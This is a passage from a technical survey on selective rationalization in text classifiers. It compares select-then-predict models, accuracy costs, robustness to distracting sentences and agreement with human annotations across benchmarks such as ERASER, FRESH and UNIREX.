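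In practice, the search covers only small changes to the input, so it provides evidence but not proof. Bassan and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest sufficient selection is NP-complete for a common type of network, even with fixed blanks. No known method can do it efficiently for every input, and the other two versions are even harder.

The order in which a model's parts run doesn't show where the decision happens. Zheng and colleagues describe a selector that first classifies the whole text, then passes on its three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the classification. A neural network could learn to imitate both steps at once. The rationale would look sensible and come before the prediction, but the selector would already have made the decision. Zheng and colleagues therefore insist that people must understand the selector, although they offer no method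 for doing so.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes "explanatory" from "causal" faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend on the explanation, so the explanation has to come first. Predict-select-verify can't have causal faithfulness because it predicts first. A hard model has causal faithfulness for the predictor, but can still lack explanatory faithfulness if its selector is dominant.

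Predict-select-verify is the better choice for someone who wants supporting evidence, because its guarantee is narrower and anyone can check it. It can't show that a word had no influence, which requires a hard model whose selector can't use words it doesn't pass on.

### Limiting what the selector can do

One way to prevent an early decision is to withhold the task from the selector. Jacovi and Goldberg say that if a selector only summarizes, without access to the final question, its output could accurately be called a summary. In 2020, they knew of no model that worked this way. With a large language model, the first call could ask for the main points of a text without mentioning any labels. But the model might infer from a film review that the task is sentiment classification, and a general summary might leave out what the predictor needs.

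Most recent methods for training selectors are less ambitious. Two papers restrict the selector, but neither restriction prevents a hidden decision. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) attributes implausible rationales to powerful selectors and limits the selector by adding noise during training. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) builds the selector from a language model's early layers, because the vectors of different tokens become too similar in later ones. A selector with fewer layers may be less able to work out the label, but according to the paper, it still needs enough layers to find the right words.

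Wäldchen and colleagues add an adversary, a second selector meant to make the predictor give the wrong answer, much like Liu and colleagues' attacker. The predictor isn't told which selector sent the information, and it may answer "Don't know!". In the census experiment, they trained the predictor to resist the adversary at least 90% of the time. The original selector then revealed a person's sex under the same penalty that had previously led it to hide this information. A larger penalty made it hide the person's sex, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

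They also prove a lower bound on how informative the selected features are. For two equally common classes and an adversary as capable as the selector, it is

$$\text{precision} \geq 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s}$$

Precision is the probability that another input with the same feature belongs to the same class. $\epsilon_c$ is the predictor's error rate with the helpful selector, $\epsilon_s$ is how often the adversary fools it, and $\kappa$ measures how differently features cluster in the two classes. If both error rates are 5%, the bound is 0.90 when $\kappa$ is 1 but only about 0.61 when $\kappa$ is 10. Wäldchen and colleagues can't confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this work, also notes that the bound covers only two classes.

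An adversary would help with "disappointed", because it could pick that word from positive reviews that contain "not disappointed", and the predictor would learn not to trust the word on its own. But the selector could still judge a review negative because it contains "Iran", then give the predictor "awful", which really is a sign of a negative review. The bound doesn't rule this out, because it only concerns how informative the chosen words are.

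**Reading one step at a time.** Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, address the selector's reasons directly. They prove that a selection gives away nothing about the label or the hidden features, beyond what the selected features themselves reveal, only if its probability doesn't depend on either. The two versions of the review both contain "disappointed", so a selector that meets this condition must be equally likely to pass on that word alone in both. Their method works as follows:

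1. Every feature starts hidden.
2. The selector decides whether to stop, using only the features revealed so far.
3. If it continues, it chooses what to reveal next, again using only what it has already seen. It can't hide anything again.
4. When it stops, the predictor uses everything revealed.

"Iran" could then influence the label only by appearing in the rationale. Words left out of the rationale would have no effect through either the selector or the predictor, and someone disputing a decision needs that guarantee.

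Existing methods don't meet the condition. In an artificial problem with ten yes/no features, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best possible accuracy for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit, which is possible only if the selection itself carries information. REAL-X failed even though its designers built it to prevent encoding. *Hide&Seek* (2026) still treats such leakage as a problem for models that select different features for each input.

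The drawback is that the selector makes its first choice before it receives any of the text, so it must make that choice in the same way for every text. With film reviews, it might always begin with the last three words. Those words could be useful, such as "acting is superb", or uninformative, such as "it's so short", but they would have to stay in the rationale either way. Each further step also needs another run of the selector. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and small images, where position is often informative. In text, the important words can be anywhere, so the rationales may have to be longer.

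## Measure the cost in accuracy

A predictor given only part of a text may get more labels wrong than one given the full text. Post-hoc scoring and predict-select-verify avoid this loss of accuracy because both keep the label predicted from the full text. The developer of a select-then-predict model has to measure the loss, and the result depends heavily on what the model is compared with.

### What to compare

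The baseline should be a full-text model with the same underlying network and training data. The hard model should select a fixed share of the text, because a selector that keeps all of it loses no accuracy but provides no explanation. Both models need to be trained with several random seeds.

Many papers on hard models don't report the accuracy of a full-text model for comparison. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* tests its method on reviews of a beer's appearance, with about 10% of the words selected. The accuracy is 98.2% in one comparison and 85.6% in another, presumably because the two follow different earlier set-ups. Neither comparison includes a full-text model, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the method loses by using only the selected words.

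Brinner and Zarrieß compared four hard models with an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier had an F1 score of 0.965 on film reviews and 0.776 on a harder task, deciding which of ten hypotheses in invasion biology a scientific abstract addresses. The hard models scored between 0.930 and 0.955 on the film reviews and between 0.618 and 0.753 on the abstracts. On the abstracts, the F1 score dropped least with the standard design, which has one selector and one predictor, and most with two later refinements of it.

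Their own network, which labels the full text, scored slightly higher than the ordinary classifier on both tasks. They attribute this to variation between training runs, which is common on the abstracts. The smallest loss on the abstracts, 2.3 points, could therefore also be partly due to chance.

### FRESH and two older models

Jain and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2020. All the models use BERT or a closely related model, and all the hard models keep the same share of each text. The scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The table shows the best variant of each method, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

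| Dataset (share kept) | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film-review sentences (20%) | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) |
| AG News (20%) | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.77 (0.18–0.78) |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) |
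| Movies (30%) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | – |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) |

FRESH scores within one point of the full-text model on two datasets and nine points below it on SST. It beats the older models on every dataset except AG News, where Lei and colleagues' model scores one point higher.

These numbers slightly overstate how well FRESH does, because its best variant changes from dataset to dataset. Using attention scores and a single span on every dataset would have lost 5.4 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the best variants. On SST, the scoring method alone changed the result by more than ten points, from 0.70 at best with gradient scores to 0.81 with attention scores.

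The older models may also have done worse than they should because Jain and colleagues cut overlong selections down to the permitted length before passing them to the predictor. A predictor that had learned from long selections then received short ones. The average of 0.77 reported for Bastings and colleagues on AG News also looks wrong. The five runs ranged from 0.18 to 0.78, so their average could be at most 0.66. The 0.77 is probably the score of a typical run.

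### Points lost and errors added

If F1 is treated like accuracy, the nine-point loss on SST raises the error by 90%, from 0.10 to 0.19. Out of 1,000 sentences, the full-text model would get about 100 wrong and FRESH about 190.

Jacovi and Goldberg report the cost of hard models in this way:

$$\text{increase in error} = \frac{(1 - s_{\text{hard}}) - (1 - s_{\text{full}})}{1 - s_{\text{full}}}$$

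where $s$ is the score of each model. Applied to FRESH's published scores, the formula gives:

| Dataset | Points lost | Error | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 9 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 90% |
| AG News | 3 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 50% |
| Movies | 1 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 20% |
| Evidence Inference | 5 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 19% |
| MultiRC | 1 | 0.32 → 0.33 | 3% |

Jacovi and Goldberg's figures match these scores for three of the five datasets. The exceptions are Evidence Inference, for which they give 9.76%, and MultiRC, for which they give 0%.

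Points lost and relative increase in errors rank the datasets differently. AG News loses fewer points than Evidence Inference, but its errors grow by a much larger percentage because the full-text model made so few. Relative error is the better measure for people who have to deal with the mistakes, such as a team that handles complaints about wrong labels, but it is unreliable when errors are rare. For Movies, the scores are rounded, so the increase could be anywhere from zero to 44%. ERASER's test set for this task also has only 200 reviews, so one point is about two reviews.

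Relative error can also make a loss look small when the full-text model has barely learned the task. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested a full-text BERT model that scored 70.7% on MultiRC and a hard model that scored 65.4%. A baseline that always gives the most common answer would have scored 54.8%. The hard model made only 18% more errors than the full-text model, but it lost a third of the full-text model's gain over the baseline. The baseline's score is therefore worth reporting alongside the other two.

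### ERASER's accuracy figures

DeYoung and colleagues also list classification scores for both kinds of model, and it is tempting to read them as a contest:

| Dataset | Best hard model | Soft model (reads everything) |
|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.920 | 0.970 |
| e-SNLI | 0.917 | 0.960 |
| CoS-E | 0.477 | 0.487 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| FEVER | 0.877 | 0.870 |
| BoolQ | 0.544 | 0.471 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.708 | 0.429 |

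The best hard model leads the soft model by 28 points on Evidence Inference, but about 24 of those points probably come from BERT, since a simpler hard pipeline without BERT scored 0.471. The articles average 4,761 tokens, which was too long for DeYoung and colleagues to run BERT over, so they gave the soft model GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. They did the same for BoolQ. The best hard model could use BERT because it never has to process a whole article at once.

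Still, selection made BERT usable on these articles in 2020. This advantage has shrunk as newer networks accept longer texts, though shorter inputs continue to take less compute.

Most of the hard models also learned from human rationales, which the soft model didn't have. The near tie on FEVER therefore doesn't show that a hard model trained on labels alone would do as well as the soft model. The hard model trained that way scored only 0.718 on FEVER. On e-SNLI, the hard model scored 0.917 with human rationales and 0.903 without them.

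### Why the cost varies

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can highlight the reasons for a decision without getting worse at making it. They attribute the loss of accuracy in hard models to a selector that summarizes imperfectly, and add that a summary may not suit some tasks, such as comparing two sentences in e-SNLI.

The most obvious factor is how much the selector may keep. Dai and Goebel varied this for image classifiers of three sizes, which select square patches of a picture instead of words. These are the accuracies on a task with ten classes, averaged over ten runs:

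| Target share selected | 5% | 15% | 25% | 45% | 75% | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 91.5% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Small model | 70.3% | 88.9% | 93.3% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| Smallest model | 63.4% | 79.7% | 87.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% | 96.8% |

With the whole image, the models' accuracies are within two points of each other, but with 5% of it, the smallest model is 28 points behind the largest. Shortening the rationale lowers a small model's accuracy much more, so a length that works with a large model may not work with a small one.

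In text, a longer selection doesn't always improve accuracy. *Boosting Explainability* reports that when FR, the model with a shared encoder, classified the look of beer, its accuracy rose from 75.8% with 11% of the words to 86.4% with 30%. But for palate, the accuracy of the paper's own method fell from 92.6% to 90.1% as the selection grew from 10% to 30%. Reviewers probably say little about palate, so the extra words may mostly have described something else.

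The number of words kept matters as well as the percentage. SST sentences average 17 words, so FRESH kept three or four words per sentence. It kept about 220 words of a typical full-length film review, which usually repeats its verdict. In a test by Jain and colleagues, people who saw a random continuous 30% of such reviews identified the sentiment 84% of the time. People who saw a random 20% of a MultiRC passage judged only 65% of answers correctly. Cutting spread-out evidence therefore lowers accuracy less when the evidence is repetitive than when each part is needed.

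Some of the accuracy loss comes from the difficulty of training the selector. Chen and colleagues have good evidence for this from SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Their full-text model had an F1 score of 87.2, and a hard model that selected sentences had 77.1. When they also trained the selector to pick the sentence containing the answer, the hard model reached 86.5, although the predictor still received only selected sentences. The same training recovered most of the loss on FEVER and more than half of it on MultiRC.

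A stronger network doesn't necessarily make the selector easier to train. When *Boosting Explainability* put BERT into the standard hard model, its selections for the smell of beer scored 32.0 out of 100 for matching human annotations, compared with 41.8 for a small recurrent network. Accuracy alone may not reveal this problem. In the paper's tests with BERT, the method with the highest accuracy for smell, 90.0%, matched the annotations only about half as well as one with 85.5% accuracy.

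### A teacher for the selector

If finding the right words is the main difficulty, the larger teacher model that Dai and Goebel use should be able to help. The small models learn from its predictions as well as its selections. These are the results for IMDB film reviews, published in January 2026, with about 10% of the tokens selected:

| Model | Full text | Hard | Hard, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
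| BERT Base (the teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

The figures are averages over ten seeds, with standard deviations of at most half a point. The hard models lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points without a teacher. When trained with a teacher, both small models did better than full-text models of the same size.

The small full-text models had no teacher, so this doesn't show that reading less improves accuracy. Ordinary distillation, where a small classifier learns from a large one's predictions, might have raised their scores just as much. Every model also received at most 256 tokens of each review, so the "full text" was often only the beginning. It is more certain that a teacher made the small hard models more accurate, by 2.5 and 2.9 points.

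Further tests on images show that nearly all of the gain came from learning the teacher's selections. The small image model scored 88.9% without a teacher, 96.8% with the complete method, and 96.7% when it learned only the teacher's selections. When it learned only the teacher's predictions, it scored 70.2%, much worse than with no teacher. A model that learned from another hard model of its own size reached 91.1%. So the small network could classify well from a few patches, but had trouble finding which ones to use.

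Dai and Goebel argue that accuracy at a fixed length is a more objective measure of a rationale than agreement with people. It is certainly cheaper, but, as they acknowledge, a selector can also score well by encoding the answer in its selection.

### Selection with larger language models

The cost can also be small with more recent models. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, trained language models with 8 billion parameters to identify suspected overdoses. A smaller network first extracts sentences about signs that experts consider relevant, such as earlier overdoses or pills at the scene. These are the macro F1 scores on 927 test reports:

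| Input | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Extracted sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Both | 0.829 | 0.831 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models do significantly worse with the highlighted sentences alone than with the full report. That is true of Llama, which lost 3.3 points, but hardly of Qwen3, which lost 0.1. Giving the model both produced the best results, but it then reads the entire report, so there is no guarantee that the other sentences didn't affect its prediction. The highlighted sentences help here by drawing attention to evidence the model would otherwise underuse.

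One reported error shows how a hard selection can go wrong. The extractor passed only two statements to the classifier, that no illicit drugs were found and that the family knew of no drug use. The classifier answered "no", but the death was an overdose. A practical advantage of separate steps is that an expert could have corrected the selection before the classifier ran.

Selection can improve accuracy when a long document contains much related but irrelevant text. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) asked language models to find the hypothesis behind a finding. The average F1 score was 0.39 with the full article and 0.50 with five well-chosen paragraphs. But when the task was to find the statistical evidence, five paragraphs chosen by a standard search gave worse results than the full article. These are extraction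 tasks, so the size of the gain may not carry over to classification.

### Distracting sentences

A hard model might also be more accurate on texts with misleading content, if its selector leaves that content out. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to each text without changing the correct label. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a positive review of a beer's look. They compared a full-text BERT model with two hard models: VIB, which draws random masks during training, and SPECTRA, which calculates its masks without random draws. Each cell shows the score on normal texts, then the score with the added sentence.

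| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, look | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

On the beer reviews, the full-text model did worse than always answering with the most common label, which would have scored 68.9%. Both hard models stayed close to 90%.

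Chen and colleagues describe the hard models as generally more robust on four of the five datasets, because their scores fell less under attack. On SQuAD, though, both hard models started so far behind the full-text model that they still scored lower after the attack. VIB ended up scoring higher than the full-text model on three datasets, and SPECTRA did so on two, one of them by only 0.3 points.

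The hotel reviews showed the opposite result because the selector chose words from the added sentence. When that sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" and "new", it did so half the time. A selector that has learned to select words like "dirty" does so wherever they appear, which leaves the predictor with less of the genuine review to weigh them against.

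The position of the added sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last, but to 40.9 when it came first. Training on human rationales had nearly closed the gap on normal texts, but it made the models more vulnerable to added sentences. On FEVER, it increased the drop from 5.2 to 8.8 points because the selector chose the added sentence more often.

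Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the selector for choosing them. This raised VIB's accuracy on attacked FEVER passages from 82.6% to 87.0% and left its accuracy on normal passages almost unchanged, at 87.6%. The selector learned to ignore sentences written to mislead it by training on unrelated ones.

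## Measure agreement with human annotations

A hard model can keep its accuracy with snippets that no reader would find convincing, and a soft method can faithfully explain a classifier that relies on odd words. Researchers therefore also measure plausibility. Once human annotations exist, researchers can check how much the explanations overlap with them without running the model again.

### Overlap and token F1

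DeYoung and colleagues considered an exact match too strict for hard selections, because one extra word rarely changes the meaning, so they used two more lenient measures.

**Intersection over union (IOU)** is the number of tokens two spans share divided by the number that either span covers. A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with any human span is above 0.5, and the F1 score is calculated from these matches.

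**Token F1** ignores spans. Precision is the share of selected tokens that people marked, recall is the share of marked tokens that the model selected, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an annotator marked "the acting is superb" in the running example, and the model selected "acting is superb". The spans share three tokens and together cover four, so the IOU is 3/4. Precision is 1 and recall is 3/4, which gives a token F1 of 0.857. Other selections do worse:

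| Selected words | IOU | Match | Token F1 | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting is superb | 0.75 | yes | 0.857 | 0.77 |
| superb | 0.25 | no | 0.400 | 0.27 |
| acting … superb (two spans) | 0.25 each | no | 0.667 | 0.53 |
| the whole review | 0.44 | no | 0.615 | 0 |

The third row shows that the two measures can diverge when a model picks scattered words. On the film reviews in ERASER, the REINFORCE model trained without annotations had the best token F1 of any hard model, 0.322, but an IOU score of only 0.012.

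The last row shows a weakness of token F1. Selecting the whole review explains nothing, yet it scores higher than selecting "superb". Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which the model and the annotator agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree on average if each had kept its number of marked tokens but chosen them at random. A model that selects all nine tokens agrees with the annotator on four of them, which is the number expected by chance, so κ is zero.

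### Scores for a ranking

A soft method doesn't select anything until someone chooses a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues avoid the choice by trying every cutoff and calculating the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. With the fictional soft scores for the film review, the cutoffs give:

| Tokens kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| … and acting | 1.00 | 0.50 |
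| … and but | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| … and the last "is" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| … and three words tied at 0.01 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Recall rises four times, by 0.25 each time. Multiplying each rise by the precision at that point and summing the products gives an area of about 0.83.

The area isn't comparable with a token F1 because it evaluates the whole ranking rather than one selection. The same ranking can lead to very different selections. Keeping the top three tokens ("superb", "acting" and "but") gives an F1 of 0.571, while keeping the best run of three consecutive tokens gives 0.857.

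The chance level also varies between datasets. A random ranking has an area roughly equal to the share of tokens people marked. In ERASER, random scores had an area of 0.014 on the clinical-trial articles, where the evidence is a tiny part of the text, and 0.594 on the short commonsense questions. An area of 0.5 would therefore be far above chance on the first dataset but below it on the second.

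### ERASER's agreement results

Agreement between people gives a rough idea of how well a model could do. DeYoung and colleagues measured it on six of their seven datasets:

| Dataset | κ between people | Token F1 between people | Token F1 of the best hard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.812 |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.799 | 0.701 |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.749 | 0.456 |
| Movies | 0.712 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
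| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.654 | 0.519 |
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.617 | 0.134 |

The human agreement figures are probably somewhat too high. On Movies, BoolQ and e-SNLI, they measure each annotator's agreement with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own vote. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents, which members of the research team annotated.

The BERT pipeline trained on annotations comes close to human agreement on FEVER, but it scores only 0.145 on the film reviews, where it has to pick whole sentences. A low score may therefore be due more to the wrong unit of text than to a poor choice of evidence.

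The annotations can also be incomplete. The people who first annotated the film reviews didn't have to mark every reason, so a model would lose precision for finding a good reason they had skipped. DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for the test reviews and for parts of some other datasets.

Agreement is only loosely related to accuracy. On e-SNLI, training the REINFORCE model on annotations raised its token F1 from 0.379 to 0.692 but barely improved its classification score.

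These are the areas for the soft scores:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

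DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention agrees better with human annotations, although LIME did better on the deletion tests. The film review results fit this conclusion well. But on FEVER, attention agrees with the annotations slightly less than random scores do, and on e-SNLI, LIME clearly agrees with them most.

Attention's high scores on BoolQ and Evidence Inference are probably artifacts. If the weights in a very long article were so small that the program treated them as equal, the curve would consist of only its two end points. A straight line between them would give an area of (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507 for Evidence Inference and 0.537 for BoolQ, close to the published values. Without these two datasets, the evidence for attention is limited to its results on the film reviews and MultiRC, and a margin of 0.012 over random on CoS-E.

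Newer comparisons haven't found an overall winner either. Sun tested three scoring methods on BERT and a similar model, measuring four properties including agreement with human annotations, and no method was consistently best on all four. Explanations that link phrases with each other agreed with people better than the other explanation formats did.

### People who read only the snippet

Overlap is an indirect measure of whether a snippet makes sense to a reader. Jain and colleagues tested this directly by having people do the predictor's task. They showed three online workers each snippet from 100 Movies texts and 100 MultiRC texts. Each worker chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated how easy the snippet was to read from 1 to 5. The majority vote counted as the answer.

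| Snippet | Movies: correct | Confidence | Readability | MultiRC: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.44 | 3.82 | 87% |
| FRESH, one span | 92% | 3.31 | 3.88 | 69% |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 3.23 | 3.63 | 65% |
| Lei and colleagues, one span | 88% | 3.39 | 4.17 | 57% |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered words | 84% | 2.97 | 2.90 | 66% |
| Random, one span | 84% | 3.18 | 3.80 | 65% |
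| Random, scattered words | 65% | 2.09 | 2.07 | 58% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH's rationales are reasonably plausible. That seems fair for the film reviews, but random snippets already reached 84%, compared with FRESH's 92%. With 100 texts, chance could account for part of that difference. On MultiRC, FRESH's best result is only four points above the result for random snippets and 18 points below the result for snippets that people had marked.

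Readers clearly preferred continuous text. They rated random words in one span almost as easy to read as the human snippets, and scattered random words about half as high. Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On MultiRC, they answered correctly less often with the continuous snippets from Lei and colleagues' model than with random ones (57% against 65%), but were slightly more confident (2.90 against 2.85).

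Researchers still combine the two kinds of measurement. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) calculates token F1 for snippets from tweets and also asks people to assign the snippets to a class.

### Training on human rationales

If agreement with people is the goal, the obvious approach is to train for it. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, built a method that balances agreement against faithfulness and accuracy. One network, the classifier, labels the full text. Another, the extractor, gives each token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens become the rationale. Training minimizes

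$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_f L_{\text{faith}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

The first term is the classifier's ordinary prediction error. The second is small when the classifier does badly without the highlighted words and well with only those words. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test these two conditions. The third term penalizes the extractor for every token whose score differs from the human mark. The weights $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_p$ balance the terms.

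Picking the top tokens has no gradient, so the faithfulness term can't train a separate extractor. The extractor learns only from the human annotations, and training changes the classifier to depend on whatever the extractor highlights. Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the two networks share an encoder, so that all three terms affect both. In both versions the classifier reads the whole text, so UNIREX is a soft method and doesn't guarantee that unhighlighted words have no effect on the prediction.

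These are results for film-review sentences, all with classifiers trained for faithfulness:

| Source of the highlights | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.449 | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| Separate extractor, trained on annotations | 0.858 | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
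| Shared encoder, trained on annotations | 0.826 | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% |

Agreement rose from 0.481 to more than 0.82, with almost no loss of accuracy. With human annotations on only 0.5% of the training sentences (fewer than 50), agreement was still about 0.75.

Rationales can agree with human annotations without being faithful. When Chan and colleagues left out the faithfulness term, comprehensiveness was only 0.142 and sufficiency was 0.255. Across five datasets, this version had the highest agreement of the methods trained on annotations and the lowest faithfulness.

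The faithfulness scores need caution because the classifier was trained on nearly the same measures later used to evaluate it. One of Chan and colleagues' control experiments shows how flexible such a classifier is. They trained it to depend on exactly the words that people had not marked. Comprehensiveness was 0.242, about the same as the 0.232 for the marked words, but sufficiency was worse, at 0.357 against 0.249. This training may suit someone who wants a classifier to rely on the reasons people give, but the result applies to the retrained classifier, not the original.

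Chan and colleagues also combine the three goals into one score. They rescale each measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average the goals with equal weights. UNIREX beats the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9% on this score. A method's score depends on which others it is compared with, and the separate measures are more useful to someone who cares mainly about faithfulness.

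### When agreement is misleading

Human annotators mark the reasons for the correct label, but an explanation should show the reasons for the label the model predicted. Chan and colleagues examined this difference using 50 film-review sentences. Five people saw each sentence with highlights and guessed which label the model had predicted. They then learned the predicted label and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fit it.

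| Highlights | Label guessed correctly | Confidence (1–4) | Fit (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 3.02 | – |
| Marked by people | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, separate extractor | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |

A2R+P is a hard model trained on annotations. Its highlights overlapped well with the human ones, but people guessed the label it predicted less than half the time, because it often predicted the wrong label from sensible words. People were more confident with its highlights than with those of any other model in the study. An evaluation based on overlap alone would have rated this model highly.

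People did best with no highlights (the first row), which is a poor result for all the methods. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the right answer in the first two rows was the true label rather than a model's prediction. The five people also agreed poorly with each other. A version of κ for more than two raters was 0.25 for their guesses and 0.16 for their ratings of fit.

A broader objection is that measuring agreement rewards persuasion. A model can learn which words people find convincing without basing its decision on them. For example, a dominant selector may react to "Iran" but select "disappointed". *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale deserves credit as a rationale, but not as an explanation of the decision. It accepts that such rationales can help suggest a possible reason or assist annotators.

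The paper adds that people have the same problem, since they can give convincing reasons even for choices that an experimenter has secretly swapped. The words an annotator marks may therefore not be the ones that determined the annotator's own label, which makes them even weaker evidence of a model's reasons.

### Flaws in the human rationales

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran the deletion tests on the human annotations instead of using the annotations to judge a model's rationales. They used six datasets and four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. In their version, both scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

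Some annotations left out information that the classifier needed. One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked evidence of the date but not the album's title, and the sufficiency score was 0.005. Other annotations missed a second piece of evidence. In an abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked one insult and overlooked another, so removing the marked words hardly affected the prediction, and comprehensiveness was 0.001.

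Although RoBERTa was the better classifier, human rationales had lower sufficiency with it than with logistic regression or a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, in five of the six datasets. This could mean that the annotations are insufficient, but RoBERTa may also react more strongly to incomplete text. Carton and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy. In four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate on the marked text alone than on the full text, either as originally trained or after training on marked text. Accuracy rose on MultiRC, where the sufficiency score was 0.85, but fell on the film-review sentences, where the score was almost the same.

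Carton and colleagues also found that the test can be misleading. For a harmless comment ("makes sense . have a good one ."), the correct annotation marks nothing. This empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.971 because the classifier outputs "no attack" for an empty text. They correct for this by comparing each score with the score for an empty input.

Deleting random words from the human rationales and measuring how fast the scores changed showed how the marked words work together. In film reviews and Wikipedia comments, the rationales were redundant, so part of a rationale was often enough. In MultiRC, an answer usually depends on two to four sentences together. Token F1 doesn't account for this difference. A model that selects half of the marked words and no others scores 0.67 on either task, even though its snippet may be enough to classify the review but not to answer the question.

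Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales can't simply serve as a gold standard. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes a related criticism, that comparing a model with one human explanation ignores other equally valid ones. One annotator could mark "the acting is superb" and another just "superb". Both would be right, but the token F1 between them is 0.4.

People disagree even more on harder tasks. For *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, four annotators each marked relevant spans in eight examples per dataset, including three that all four annotated. Agreement was high on one set of easy science questions, moderate on two other datasets and generally low on the rest. The paper still uses the annotations to compare models, reporting the area under the curve along with F1 at fixed shares of the text from 10% to 50%. This avoids choosing a single cutoff but doesn't make the annotations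 more reliable.

### Language models that mark their own evidence
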